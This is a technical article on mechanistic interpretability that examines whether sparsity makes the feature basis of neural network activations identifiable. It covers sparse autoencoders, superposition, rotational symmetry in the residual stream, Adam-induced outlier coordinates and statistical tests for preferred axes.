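# Sparsity and the choice of feature basis in neural representations

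## Features, bases and identifiability

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a vector $x$ of $M$ numbers, called activations, that represents the input. Much research on neural networks assumes that $x$ encodes recognisable properties of the input (the text is in French, the picture contains a dog) and that each property, or feature, has its own direction in the $M$-dimensional space of activations. The individual entries of $x$, often called neurons, do not reliably match these features one for one. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Researchers therefore look for a different set of axes. They most often require sparsity, which means that only a few of the new coordinates should be nonzero on any given input.

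Results from compressed sensing and dictionary learning support the demand for sparsity. Compressed sensing studies how to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Dictionary learning estimates, from data alone, the building blocks that make up the data. Both fields have theorems showing that a sparse description is unique under stated conditions. If those conditions hold in a trained network, the sparse axes are a property of its activations rather than the analyst's choice. How often they hold is unclear, and the question is harder to settle because people use the same words for different claims.

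### Dictionaries and codes

A basis is a choice of axes. Turn the axes on a sheet of graph paper and every point gets new coordinates, though no point has moved. The sparse approach chooses axes for activations by writing

$$x \approx Dz.$$

Here the dictionary $D$ is a matrix with $M$ rows and $N$ columns. Each column, called an atom, is a candidate feature direction. The code $z$ is a vector of $N$ coefficients, each giving the amount of one atom in the activation $x$. With four atoms $d_1, \dots, d_4$ and the code $z = (3, 0, 4, 0)$, the activation is $3d_1 + 4d_3$.

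A code is dense if most of its entries are non-zero, sparse if few are, and $k$-sparse if at most $k$ are. Three common measures of a code's size are L0, L1 and L2. L0 counts the non-zero entries, which gives 2 for the example. L1 adds up their absolute values, which gives $3 + 4 = 7$. L2 is the ordinary length of the vector, which is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$.

A dictionary with as many linearly independent atoms as the representation has dimensions ($N = M$) is complete, and each activation $x$ has exactly one code $z$ that satisfies $x = Dz$. An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than dimensions ($N > M$), so the system $x = Dz$ has fewer equations than unknowns. If it has any solution, it has infinitely many, and a further requirement, usually sparsity, is needed to select among them.

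The idea that activations are sums of feature directions is an assumption with some support. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, added a vision network's representations of an elephant and of a pink ball, and got something close to its representation of a picture with both. They found the same additivity in ten further examples, which is a small sample, and did not find it in the raw pixels. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a theoretical argument about networks that learn to classify inputs generated from hidden variables. They prove that at the best possible solution, the part of the representation that matters for the labels is a linear function of those variables, provided that the representation has at least as many dimensions as the label probabilities depend on. Below that number, the best solution is generically nonlinear.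 In a simulation where the threshold was eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at widths two, four and six, and both came close to zero error from eight up. Trained networks need not reach the global optimum of a classification loss, so for them the linear model remains a working hypothesis.

### The rotation problem

Suppose that dense codes are allowed. Take a rotation, meaning multiplication by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which preserves all lengths and angles (reflections count as well). Since $R^{\top}R$ is the identity,

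$$x = Dz = (DR^{\top})(Rz).$$

The rotated code $Rz$, paired with the dictionary $DR^{\top}$, reconstructs every activation exactly as well as the original pair, so more data cannot distinguish the two. There is therefore no reason to think that any individual coordinate of $z$, such as the seventh, means anything.

The same difficulty arises in statistics with latent-variable models, which explain data through unobserved quantities. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as the order, sign and scale of the features. *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (2022) describes dense latent variables as "unidentifiable up to an arbitrary rotation". The freedom is wider than rotation, because any invertible matrix could replace $R$ if its inverse replaced $R^{\top}$. Only rotations remain if the analyst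 requires the code's coordinates to be uncorrelated and have equal variance.

The proposed remedy is to require a sparse code, because most rotations make a sparse code dense. For example, rotating the first two axes of $z = (3, 0, 4, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives roughly $(2.12, 2.12, 4, 0)$. Rotation preserves the L2 norm, which stays at 5, but L0 rises from 2 to 3 and L1 from 7 to about 8.24. Penalising either L0 or L1 therefore favours the original axes.

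A single vector is weak evidence for a choice of axes, though. Rotating the first and third axes by about 53 degrees instead turns the same code into $(5, 0, 0, 0)$, which is sparser than the original. But this rotation can make other inputs less sparse, as when it turns $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ into $(0.6, 0, -0.8, 0)$. The preferred axes therefore depend on the whole collection of activations, and on how often features occur without each other. Zhao (2026) describes the two extremes in *From Approximation to Emergence*. If two coordinates are always active together, rotating their axes loses no sparsity, whereas if inputs tend to activate one at a time, most rotations destroy the sparsity. Zhao also notes that when two features always occur together, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. Sparsity rules out many of the equivalent descriptions, but some can remain.

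A second rotation, easily confused with this one, acts on the network's own activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the layers read from and write to a shared vector called the residual stream. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that rotating this vector and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the residual streams of separately trained transformers with the same architecture appeared to differ, to a first approximation, by a random rotation. A dictionary learned on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would have, but a single corrective rotation recovered most of the lost accuracy.

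Sparsity does not prevent this kind of rotation. If $x$ becomes $Qx$ for some orthogonal matrix $Q$, the dictionary $D$ becomes $QD$ and the code $z$ stays the same, so it is just as sparse. A sparsity requirement can still, if it works, locate the feature directions wherever training put them.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Overcomplete dictionaries would be an odd choice if networks had a dimension to spare for each feature. The reason for using them is superposition, the encoding of more features than dimensions along directions that are not perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues showed it in a deliberately tiny setting. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80%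 of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. (Usage varies: Klindt and colleagues also speak of superposition when feature directions overlap although there are dimensions enough for all of them.)

Reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why interference is tolerable when features are rare. A single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two on-off features. The positive part of $h$ is the estimate of the first feature, and the positive part of $-h$ is the estimate of the second. These estimates are wrong only when both features are on at once. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, the estimates recover a share $1 - p/(1-p)$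 of each feature's variance, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$. The best linear estimate never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are.

The standard tool for undoing superposition in trained networks is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network trained on activations from the network under study. Its encoder maps $x$ to a wide code $z$ in one pass, typically by multiplying by a matrix, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. Its decoder multiplies $z$ by a matrix whose columns serve as the dictionary, then adds another bias. In the common version that Zhao describes, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a constant times the L1 norm of the code. TopK versions drop the penalty, keep the $k$ largest entries of the code and set the rest to zero.

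### Two senses of "axis-aligned"

People who call a representation axis-aligned may mean either of two things, and it matters which axes they have in mind.

Researchers who speak of a feature basis may mean the neurons, with each feature on one entry of $x$. Elhage and colleagues call such features "basis-aligned" and point out that this makes sense only where there is a privileged basis, a set of axes that something in the model or its training treats differently from other directions. An activation function that acts on each entry separately creates one. The residual stream is not designed to have one, but *Off-Axis, On Purpose* notes that one emerges in practice. Researchers attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of coordinates.

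They may instead mean that each feature has its own entry of the code $z$, whatever the neurons do. Shi and colleagues' simplest case shows the difference. It starts with two features on two neurons and rotates them by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost, so the rotation is just an inconvenient choice of coordinates, not superposition. A dictionary whose atoms are the two rotated directions gives each feature its own code entry again.

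Zhou and Klindt prove a result in each sense. For neurons, they show that each neuron encodes exactly one hidden variable, given as many neurons as variables, non-negative activations of fixed variance, and a preference for small activations. In their simulations, every configuration recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly up to linear mixing, but only the combination of sparse data and non-negative outputs then slowly reached one variable per neuron. For codes, each neuron may still mix several variables, which sparse dictionary learning on the activations then separates. This second result requires sparse variables and a condition on how the network's task compresses them.

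Each entry in an SAE's code corresponds to one of the SAE's atoms by construction, so calling the code axis-aligned is informative only if it means that the features align with those atoms too.

### Four claims that need separate checks

Klindt and colleagues argue for sparse features in three steps, which they restated in a journal article, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026). Networks trained to classify recover the hidden variables behind the data up to a linear map, sparse coding undoes the map, and measures of interpretability check the result. These steps do not yet form a complete argument. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that the theorem behind the first step assumes the representation has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, whereas in superposition it has fewer.

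A complete argument of this form would involve four claims: the code is unique for a given dictionary, the dictionary is unique, the dictionary matches the features the network uses, and people can interpret those features. Each claim can fail while others hold, so each needs its own check. The sections below cover the checks in this order.

Even when the dictionary is fully known, two codes can produce the same activation. Shi and colleagues place three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. The vectors sum to zero, so the codes $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$ both give $x = 0$. If only one non-negative feature is ever active, the activation determines the code for these same vectors. Uniqueness therefore depends on both the dictionary and how many atoms are active together. One sufficient condition is low mutual coherence, meaning that the largest absolute cosine similarity between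 two different atoms is small. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it "poorly understood" whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet conditions of this sort.

Uniqueness of the dictionary is harder to establish, and compressed sensing does not settle it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes compressed sensing as sparse coding with a fixed dictionary. Nobody knows a trained network's dictionary in advance, and Klindt and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic to assume a known one. Showing that a feature's value can be read from the activations doesn't help much either, since Shi and colleagues stress that this is possible while the dictionary stays unidentified. An obvious test is to train several SAEs and compare their atoms. Disagreement counts against having found the right dictionary, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems,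 because all the runs may have settled on the same wrong one.

Even a unique dictionary might describe regularities in the activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an SAE feature can have a single clear meaning and help to reconstruct the activations without being a causally meaningful unit. Testing for a causal role requires intervening on the network, by setting one code entry to zero or adding an atom to the activation, and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Recovery theorems typically define "true features" as the variables that generated the data, but a network trained on a narrow task may not use many of those variables. Klindt and colleagues admit that assuming such variables exist is controversial, "akin to positing the existence of an ideal Platonic reality".

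Interpretability is the easiest of the four to observe, which is probably why it is so often used as a proxy for the rest. Because the true features are unknown, Klindt and colleagues explicitly use it this way, assuming that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. Sparse codes tend to score well on interpretability. In a 2012 experiment on word vectors that they cite, precision on an interpretability task was 46% for a standard dense method and 92% for a sparse one. But a network may rely on a feature that no human has a concept for; Elhage and colleagues imagine a protein-folding model that has discovered an unfamiliar chemical structure. A good score also need not mean that training found the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several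 standard evaluations.

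## How much rotational freedom a representation has

The axes of a representation are arbitrary to the extent that the rest of the network can adapt to a change in them. If the next step is a linear map with trainable weights, it can undo a rotation exactly, and often other invertible linear maps too. The difference matters when looking for features, because a rotation preserves the angles between feature directions, while a general linear map can make perpendicular features nearly parallel.

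### Where the freedom comes from

Collect many activations as the columns of a matrix $X$ and factorise it as $X = AB$, with $K$ columns in $A$ and $K$ rows in $B$. If $A$ is a dictionary and $B$ holds the codes, this is $x = Dz$ for a whole dataset at once. As with a single activation, any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $Q$ gives an equally good factorisation:

$$X = AB = (AQ)(Q^{-1}B).$$

When $X = AB$ has rank $K$, every factorisation with inner dimension $K$ has the form $(AQ)(Q^{-1}B)$ for some invertible $Q$. In any such factorisation $A'B'$, the columns of $A'$ must span the same space as those of $A$, so $A' = AQ$, and $AQB' = AB$ then gives $B' = Q^{-1}B$. The data therefore leave the $K^2$ entries of $Q$ undetermined, which is 589,824 numbers at $K = 768$, the width of the smallest GPT-2 language model.

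An L2 penalty on both factors removes part of this freedom. Suppose training also minimises $\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2$, the sum of all squared entries. At the minimum, no small change of the form $Q = I + \epsilon S$ can lower the penalty. To first order the two terms change by $2\epsilon\,\mathrm{tr}(S A^\top A)$ and $-2\epsilon\,\mathrm{tr}(S BB^\top)$, and these cancel for every $S$ only if $A^\top A = BB^\top$. Call this common matrix $G$. If another $Q$ also reaches the minimum, then $Q^\top G Q = Q^{-1} G Q^{-\top}$, which rearranges to $PGP = G$ with $P = QQ^\top$. The only positive definite solution is $P = I$, so $Q$ is orthogonal. Every orthogonal $Q$ reaches the minimum, since rotation preserves sums of squares.

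When the factors are single numbers, writing 6 as $6 \times 1$ gives a penalty of $36 + 1 = 37$, while $\sqrt{6} \times \sqrt{6}$ gives the minimum, 12. The only remaining choice is whether both factors are positive or both negative. For $K = 768$, the penalty still leaves $K(K-1)/2 = 294{,}528$ free parameters, which together specify a rotation.

A loss that uses representations only through inner products also leaves their rotation undetermined. Word-embedding models score a word against its context by $u \cdot v$, and contrastive models score an image against a caption in much the same way. Rotating all the vectors by the same $R$ leaves the loss unchanged, since $(Ru)\cdot(Rv) = u^\top R^\top R v = u \cdot v$. If $u$ and $v$ come from separate tables, the freedom again extends to any invertible map $Q$, because $(Q^\top u)\cdot(Q^{-1}v) = u \cdot v$. Scaling all vectors to unit length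 before comparing them limits the freedom to rotations again.

The freedom to rotate a transformer's residual stream has a similar derivation. A layer with a reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, a writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and some function $h$ in between computes

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + W_{\text{out}}\,h(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

Suppose a layer updates the residual stream $x$ to $x_{\text{new}} = x + W_{\text{out}}h(W_{\text{in}}x)$. If we replace $x$ by $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^{-1}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$, the layer computes $Qx + QW_{\text{out}}h(W_{\text{in}}Q^{-1}Qx) = Qx_{\text{new}}$. Doing this at every layer, and multiplying the embedding matrix by $Q$ and the final output matrix by $Q^{-1}$, changes the residual stream's activations without changing the model's outputs. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah,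 2023) gives this as the reason to expect no privileged basis in the residual stream, and states it for any full-rank $Q$. In practice, transformers normalise the residual stream by its length before each layer reads it, which limits this freedom to rotations because most other maps don't preserve length.

An overcomplete dictionary $D$ adds a different kind of freedom, because $D(z + n) = Dz$ for any vector $n$ with $Dn = 0$. If $D$ has $N$ columns and rank $M$, these vectors form a null space of dimension $N - M$. With 768 dimensions and sixteen times as many atoms, the null space has 11,520 dimensions. The analyst can also choose a different $n$ for every activation, whereas $Q$ had to be the same for the whole dataset.

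For a fixed dictionary, an L2 penalty on the code selects one solution, but usually a dense one. In the earlier example of three unit vectors at 120 degrees, let the activation be the first atom. The codes $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(2/3, -1/3, -1/3)$ both give this activation, but the first has squared length 1 and the second has squared length $2/3$, so the penalty selects the second, which is dense.

### Gaussian factors and unsupervised disentanglement

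Statisticians met the rotation problem long before neural networks, in factor analysis. The method explains observed variables, originally scores on mental tests, through a few hidden factors:

$$x = Wf + \varepsilon, \qquad f \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi),$$

with $\Psi$ diagonal. The observed scores are then Gaussian with covariance $WW^\top + \Psi$. Replacing $W$ by $WR^\top$ leaves that covariance as it was, and a Gaussian has no other structure beyond its mean, so even unlimited data cannot separate the two. One analyst may report a verbal and a numerical ability. Another may rotate by 45 degrees and report a general ability plus a leaning towards words or numbers, with an identical fit.

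No rotation can be ruled out because $f$ is assumed to be Gaussian. Its density depends only on the length of $f$, so rotation leaves the density unchanged. Among distributions with independent coordinates, only the Gaussian has this property. Independent factors that are not Gaussian become dependent under most rotations, and independent component analysis, covered in a later section, uses this to find them.

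That solution requires $W$ to be linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, allowed any smooth invertible mixing and showed that independence then determines almost nothing. Given two observed variables, let $y_1 = F(x_1)$ be the cumulative distribution of $x_1$, and let $y_2 = F(x_2 \mid x_1)$ be that of $x_2$ given $x_1$. Both are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other, whatever produced the data. Starting from $x_2$ instead gives another independent pair.

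Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) brought the argument to deep generative models in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement here means giving each underlying factor of variation its own coordinate. They proved that if a model has at least two independent hidden variables with a joint density, infinitely many invertible functions mix every variable into every other while leaving the joint distribution unchanged. The proof constructs functions that reshape each variable into a standard Gaussian, rotate the result, and reverse the reshaping. A model with mixed variables produces exactly the same data as the original if its decoder first undoes the mixing, so no loss based on the data alone can tell the two models apart. When they trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, random seeds and tuning settings seemed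 to matter more than the choice of method.

Sparsity does not by itself get around the theorem. A Laplace distribution concentrates near zero, but it has a density and factorises, so the theorem covers it. Codes with exact zeros have no density, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The theorem also requires a decoder flexible enough to absorb a nonlinear mixing, which the linear decoder $Dz$ is not. Uniqueness therefore depends on the linear decoder as much as on sparsity, and anyone claiming to have found unique features has to justify both assumptions.

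### Networks identified up to a linear map

Labels restore some determinacy. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that assign probabilities to outputs $y$ given an input $s$ by

$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp(f(s)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(s)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

Standard classifiers have this form, as do language models, where $f(s)$ is the final representation of the text and $g(y)$ is the output vector of the token $y$. Pick a reference output $y_0$. The denominator cancels in the log ratio:

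$$\log\frac{p(y\mid s)}{p(y_0\mid s)} = (g(y)-g(y_0))\cdot f(s).$$

Suppose we choose $M$ outputs whose difference vectors $g(y) - g(y_0)$ are linearly independent and stack those vectors as the rows of a matrix $L$. Let a second model have representation $f'$ and a matrix $L'$ built from the same outputs. If the two models give the same probabilities for every input, then $Lf(s) = L'f'(s)$, and hence $f'(s) = L'^{-1}Lf(s)$ as long as $L'$ is also invertible. The same matrix $L'^{-1}L$ therefore maps one representation to the other on every input, however nonlinear the networks that compute them are.

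This is much better than the nonlinear case, where the mixing could be almost anything. But it still allows any invertible linear map, as matrix factorisation does, and it applies only to the layer just before the output, when two models make identical predictions. It also does not establish whether either representation matches the variables behind the data.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) supply that last part in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They assume that the hidden variables lie on a sphere, that each class's examples cluster around that class's direction in a particular bell-shaped pattern, that the class directions are varied enough, and that an invertible function turns the variables into inputs. Under these assumptions, a classifier that minimises the cross-entropy loss recovers the hidden variables up to a linear map. Real data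 may well violate the clustering assumption, which is hard to check because nobody can observe the hidden variables.

### What breaks the symmetry

A rotation is no longer harmless when a function acts on each coordinate separately. The ReLU, a common activation function, sets negative entries to zero, so it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotating $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The only invertible linear maps that commute with a ReLU are those that reorder the coordinates and rescale each by a positive factor. Such a function acts on the hidden neurons inside a transformer layer, which makes those neurons special to the computation, although superposition can still put several features on one neuron.

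The residual stream has no such function, so the privileged basis that emerges there needs another explanation. The first hint of this basis came when Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is odd if the axes are arbitrary, because a feature pointing in a random direction contributes only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of the $d$ coordinates. Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had outliers.

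To measure the asymmetry without an arbitrary threshold, they used kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. In many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction are approximately independent Gaussian draws, up to scale, and sums of such draws are also Gaussian. So if the features point in random directions, the kurtosis across the coordinates of a single activation should be 3. The measured values were far higher, but after a fixed random rotation of the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

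Layer normalisation was one of three suspected causes of the heavy tails. The standard version depends slightly on the axes, since it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then scales each one by its own learned factor. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that subtracts nothing and scales all coordinates by one shared factor. The model trained just as well, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

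The next candidate explanation was limited numerical precision. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so it might be useful to keep large and small features on separate coordinates. But rotating all the weights of the trained model changed its loss by less than the variation between random seeds. In a more informative experiment, models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers also performed like the baseline. Their residual streams had kurtosis near 3, but when all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates, where the layers did their computing. When each layer had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished. The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, and depend on many layers sharing those axes.

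That left Adam, the optimiser. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so training in rotated coordinates and rotating back gives the same model. Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of that coordinate's gradient size:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $m_i$ and $v_i$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square. On the first step this amounts to taking the sign of each entry. A gradient of $(3, 4)$ produces a step along $(1, 1)$. In coordinates rotated so that the same gradient reads $(5, 0)$, the step goes along $(1, 0)$, exactly in line with the gradient.

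Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the likely cause of outlier coordinates by elimination, but did not claim to have proved it. A later replication tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout with gradient descent. This is convincing evidence that Adam is the cause, at least at this scale. How Adam's scaling produces outlier coordinates remains unexplained.

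### Testing for a privileged basis

Coordinate kurtosis is the easiest test to run, since it needs only a batch of activations and a random rotation for comparison. A high value shows that the axes are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show where most features point, because a single outlier coordinate can produce it. If 1,279 coordinates are ordinary Gaussian draws and one is 20 times their standard deviation, the kurtosis of the whole vector is about 74. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary either. Elhage and colleagues note that it could also arise if the features' own activations were Gaussian.

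A more demanding test is whether a reader can use only a few neurons at a time. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, took 8,192 neurons from the last convolutional layer of VGG16, an image classifier, and trained decision trees on them to recognise 16 kinds of object. Each decision compares a weighted sum $w^\top x$ with a threshold, and an L1 penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. They then multiplied the activations by a dense orthogonal matrix $Q$ and trained the trees again. Without the penalty, this rotation cannot matter, because $(Qw)^\top Qx = w^\top x$ and so a tree with weights $Qw$ makes the same decisions as before. The penalty can make the rotation matter, since $Qw$ is generally dense even when $w$ is sparse.

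At a mild penalty, both trees had a test error of 7.91%, but the tree on the original axes used 1,366 neurons and the rotated tree used all 8,192 coordinates. Over a wide range of penalties, the rotated tree did not become sparse at all. When it did, it used 335 coordinates and had an error of 11.34%, compared with 408 neurons and 9.56% for the sparse tree on the original axes. The contrast at the mild penalty is better evidence than this gap in error, which amounts to about 57 of 3,200 test images, comes from a single rotation, and is between trees that are not equally sparse.

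VGG16's architecture rules out most rotated versions of the representation, because the neurons in question pass through ReLUs and cannot be negative, while rotated coordinates generally can. Hada and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the cause must lie in the network's training rather than its architecture because it could have learned mixed features. VGG16's neurons carry class information in small groups, not one feature per neuron. In their experiments, a tree that tests a single neuron at each decision grew to 1,381 nodes and still misclassified 21.2% of the test images.

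Both tests so far concern the neurons' own axes. An analyst may care more about whether the data have any preferred axes at all. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a significance test for this and applies it to CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. The test first computes the singular vectors of the embedding matrix, which gives all directions the same variance, so that an elongated cloud of points does not by itself count as structure. It then measures how far the data depart from a Gaussian along these directions, using the average absolute excess kurtosis and the maximum of the varimax criterion (a measure of sparsity) over all rotations. For comparison, it recomputes both statistics after applying an independent random rotation to each embedding, which preserves the embedding's length.

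On ImageNet photographs, kurtosis and varimax both differed clearly from their values in the randomised versions. When Zhao and colleagues fed CLIP images of pure noise, the p-values were 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for varimax, so the structure comes from the content of the images and not simply from CLIP's processing. But data can pass the test without sparse features, and one of their own examples of a rotation-sensitive distribution is a mixture of two Gaussian clusters. A significant result is therefore a reason to look for preferred axes, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the right criterion for finding them.

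The fourth test looks at what the network does with a direction. Push an activation by $\delta$ and model the change further down the network as

$$\text{response} = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|d_i\cdot\delta|^p\Big),$$

where the $d_i$ are candidate feature directions, the $w_i$ their sensitivities, and $\phi$ a function of one number. If $p = 2$, the sum is a quadratic form. After allowing for each direction's own sensitivity, pushing along a mixture of two directions works exactly as well as pushing along either alone, so neither is privileged. If $p$ is above 2, mixtures need a harder push.

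Researchers ran this test on Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. They rotated residual-stream activations towards a direction, keeping their length fixed, and recorded the angle at which a late layer first responded strongly. They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions and fitted a curve to the results to get $p$.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
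| Most active SAE atoms | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised to change later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for concept differences held in five other language models, and $p$ fell back to 2 as the researchers turned those directions towards random ones. The effect is consistent but small. Under this formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a single direction does. That is 6% larger for $p = 2.42$, compared with 41% larger if the two directions were completely independent. A high $p$ is also not enough to identify a feature. When the researchers searched directly for directions that maximise $p$, early results included many that did not otherwise behave like features.

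Guda proposes a different kind of privileged direction, the output direction of the token the model is about to predict, which changes from prompt to prompt. The main intervention applied a fixed random rotation, at every generation step, to the highest-variance directions perpendicular to that direction. This changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts, while rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace had no visible effect for about 23 tokens. But high-variance directions probably hold more of the activation, so rotating them also moves it further, and that alone might explain much of the gap. The intervention also differs from the symmetry derived above because it rotates the activations without rotating the weights, which would change any trained network's output.

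### Reading features from the neurons directly

If training gives the residual stream a privileged basis, we may not need a new basis to read concepts from it. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, argue that the signs of its existing coordinates are enough. For a concept such as animals, they take about 50 example tokens and find the coordinates whose signs best separate these tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. They then score each token by the share of those coordinates on which it has the expected sign.

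Across four language models and 175 concepts, the scores ranked a random member of a concept above a random non-member at least 99.5% of the time. On held-out tokens in Gemma 3-4B the figure was 99.0%, against 97.1% for the best single feature of a trained SAE. Nalagatla and colleagues also built a dictionary of 16,000 sign patterns from the model's output matrix, without any training, and used it to classify documents. With one feature, the dictionary reached 83.7% accuracy and the SAE reached 89.1%. With 50 features, both reached about 94.5%. So the SAE did better when the classifier could use only a few features, which is the case a sparse code is meant for.

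The two controls do not test whether the neurons are the right axes, because neither involves a rotation. In untrained networks, at most 11 of the 175 concepts were detectable, so the structure comes from training. Shuffling the signs among the coordinates destroyed next-token prediction, but it would do so in any basis, because it breaks the match between the activation and the weights applied to it.

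Signs should work in a rotated basis too. Along a random axis, two vectors at an angle $\theta$ have the same sign with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. With 2,560 coordinates, the width of Gemma 3-4B, the share of matching signs estimates that probability to within about one percentage point. Signs in almost any basis therefore show which tokens lie close together, as tokens of the same concept usually do. The finding that setting all magnitudes to 1 preserves 56–94% of top-five next-token predictions may not depend on the original basis either. After a random rotation, the coordinates are Gaussian, and a vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with its own signs. That is higher than the similarity of about 0.71 for the single-outlier vector described above in the privileged basis.

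The features that Nalagatla and colleagues find are also much closer to directions spread across many neurons than to single neurons with a meaning. A typical feature involves 44 coordinates in the residual stream of Gemma 3-4B and 181 in that of Qwen3-32B. Flipping a concept's signs during a forward pass lowered the model's preference for that concept's tokens, but only once the flip covered roughly 200 to 500 coordinates. The study lacks an easy control, which would be to multiply the activations by a random orthogonal matrix, rerun the procedure, and count how many coordinates still separate each concept from the rest of the vocabulary. A sharp drop would be evidence that the neurons' axes are special.

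## Choosing a constraint that rules out rotations

A constraint can single out one orientation of the code only if rotation changes both the penalty on a given code and the distribution of the data. If either stays the same, every orientation has the same average penalty.

An L2 penalty cannot rule out rotations, because rotation preserves length. L0, L1, TopK and non-negativity depend on the individual coordinates, so rotation does affect them, but they still cannot identify a basis if the data has no preferred axes. Suppose the codes follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, with $N$ independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the codes leaves this distribution unchanged, so the average of any penalty is the same in every orientation. For L1, each coordinate has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so the average total is about $0.80N$ before and after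 rotation. In a finite sample, some orientation will have the lowest L1 by chance and an optimiser will return it, so getting an answer is not evidence that the data has preferred axes.

### Two features that sometimes occur together

Take two features with perpendicular directions, each of size 1 when active. Inputs with neither feature have zero L1 in any orientation, so only the others matter. Among those, let a share $q$ have both features. Rotating the code by an angle $t$ between 0 and 45 degrees gives

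$$(1,0)\to(\cos t,\ \sin t),\qquad (0,1)\to(-\sin t,\ \cos t),\qquad (1,1)\to(\cos t-\sin t,\ \cos t+\sin t).$$

An input with one feature then has an L1 of $\cos t+\sin t$, and an input with both has $2\cos t$. The mean is

$$(1-q)(\cos t+\sin t)+2q\cos t=(1+q)\cos t+(1-q)\sin t.$$

This equals $1+q$ on the true axes and $\sqrt 2\approx 1.414$ at 45 degrees for every $q$. In between, the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, so its lowest point is always at one of the two ends. The true axes give the lower value only if $q<\sqrt2-1\approx 0.414$.

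After a 45-degree rotation, one axis measures the sum of the two features and the other measures their difference. An input with both features then has one non-zero entry instead of two, while an input with a single feature has two instead of one. If the features occur together often enough, the rotated basis gives fewer non-zero entries on average.

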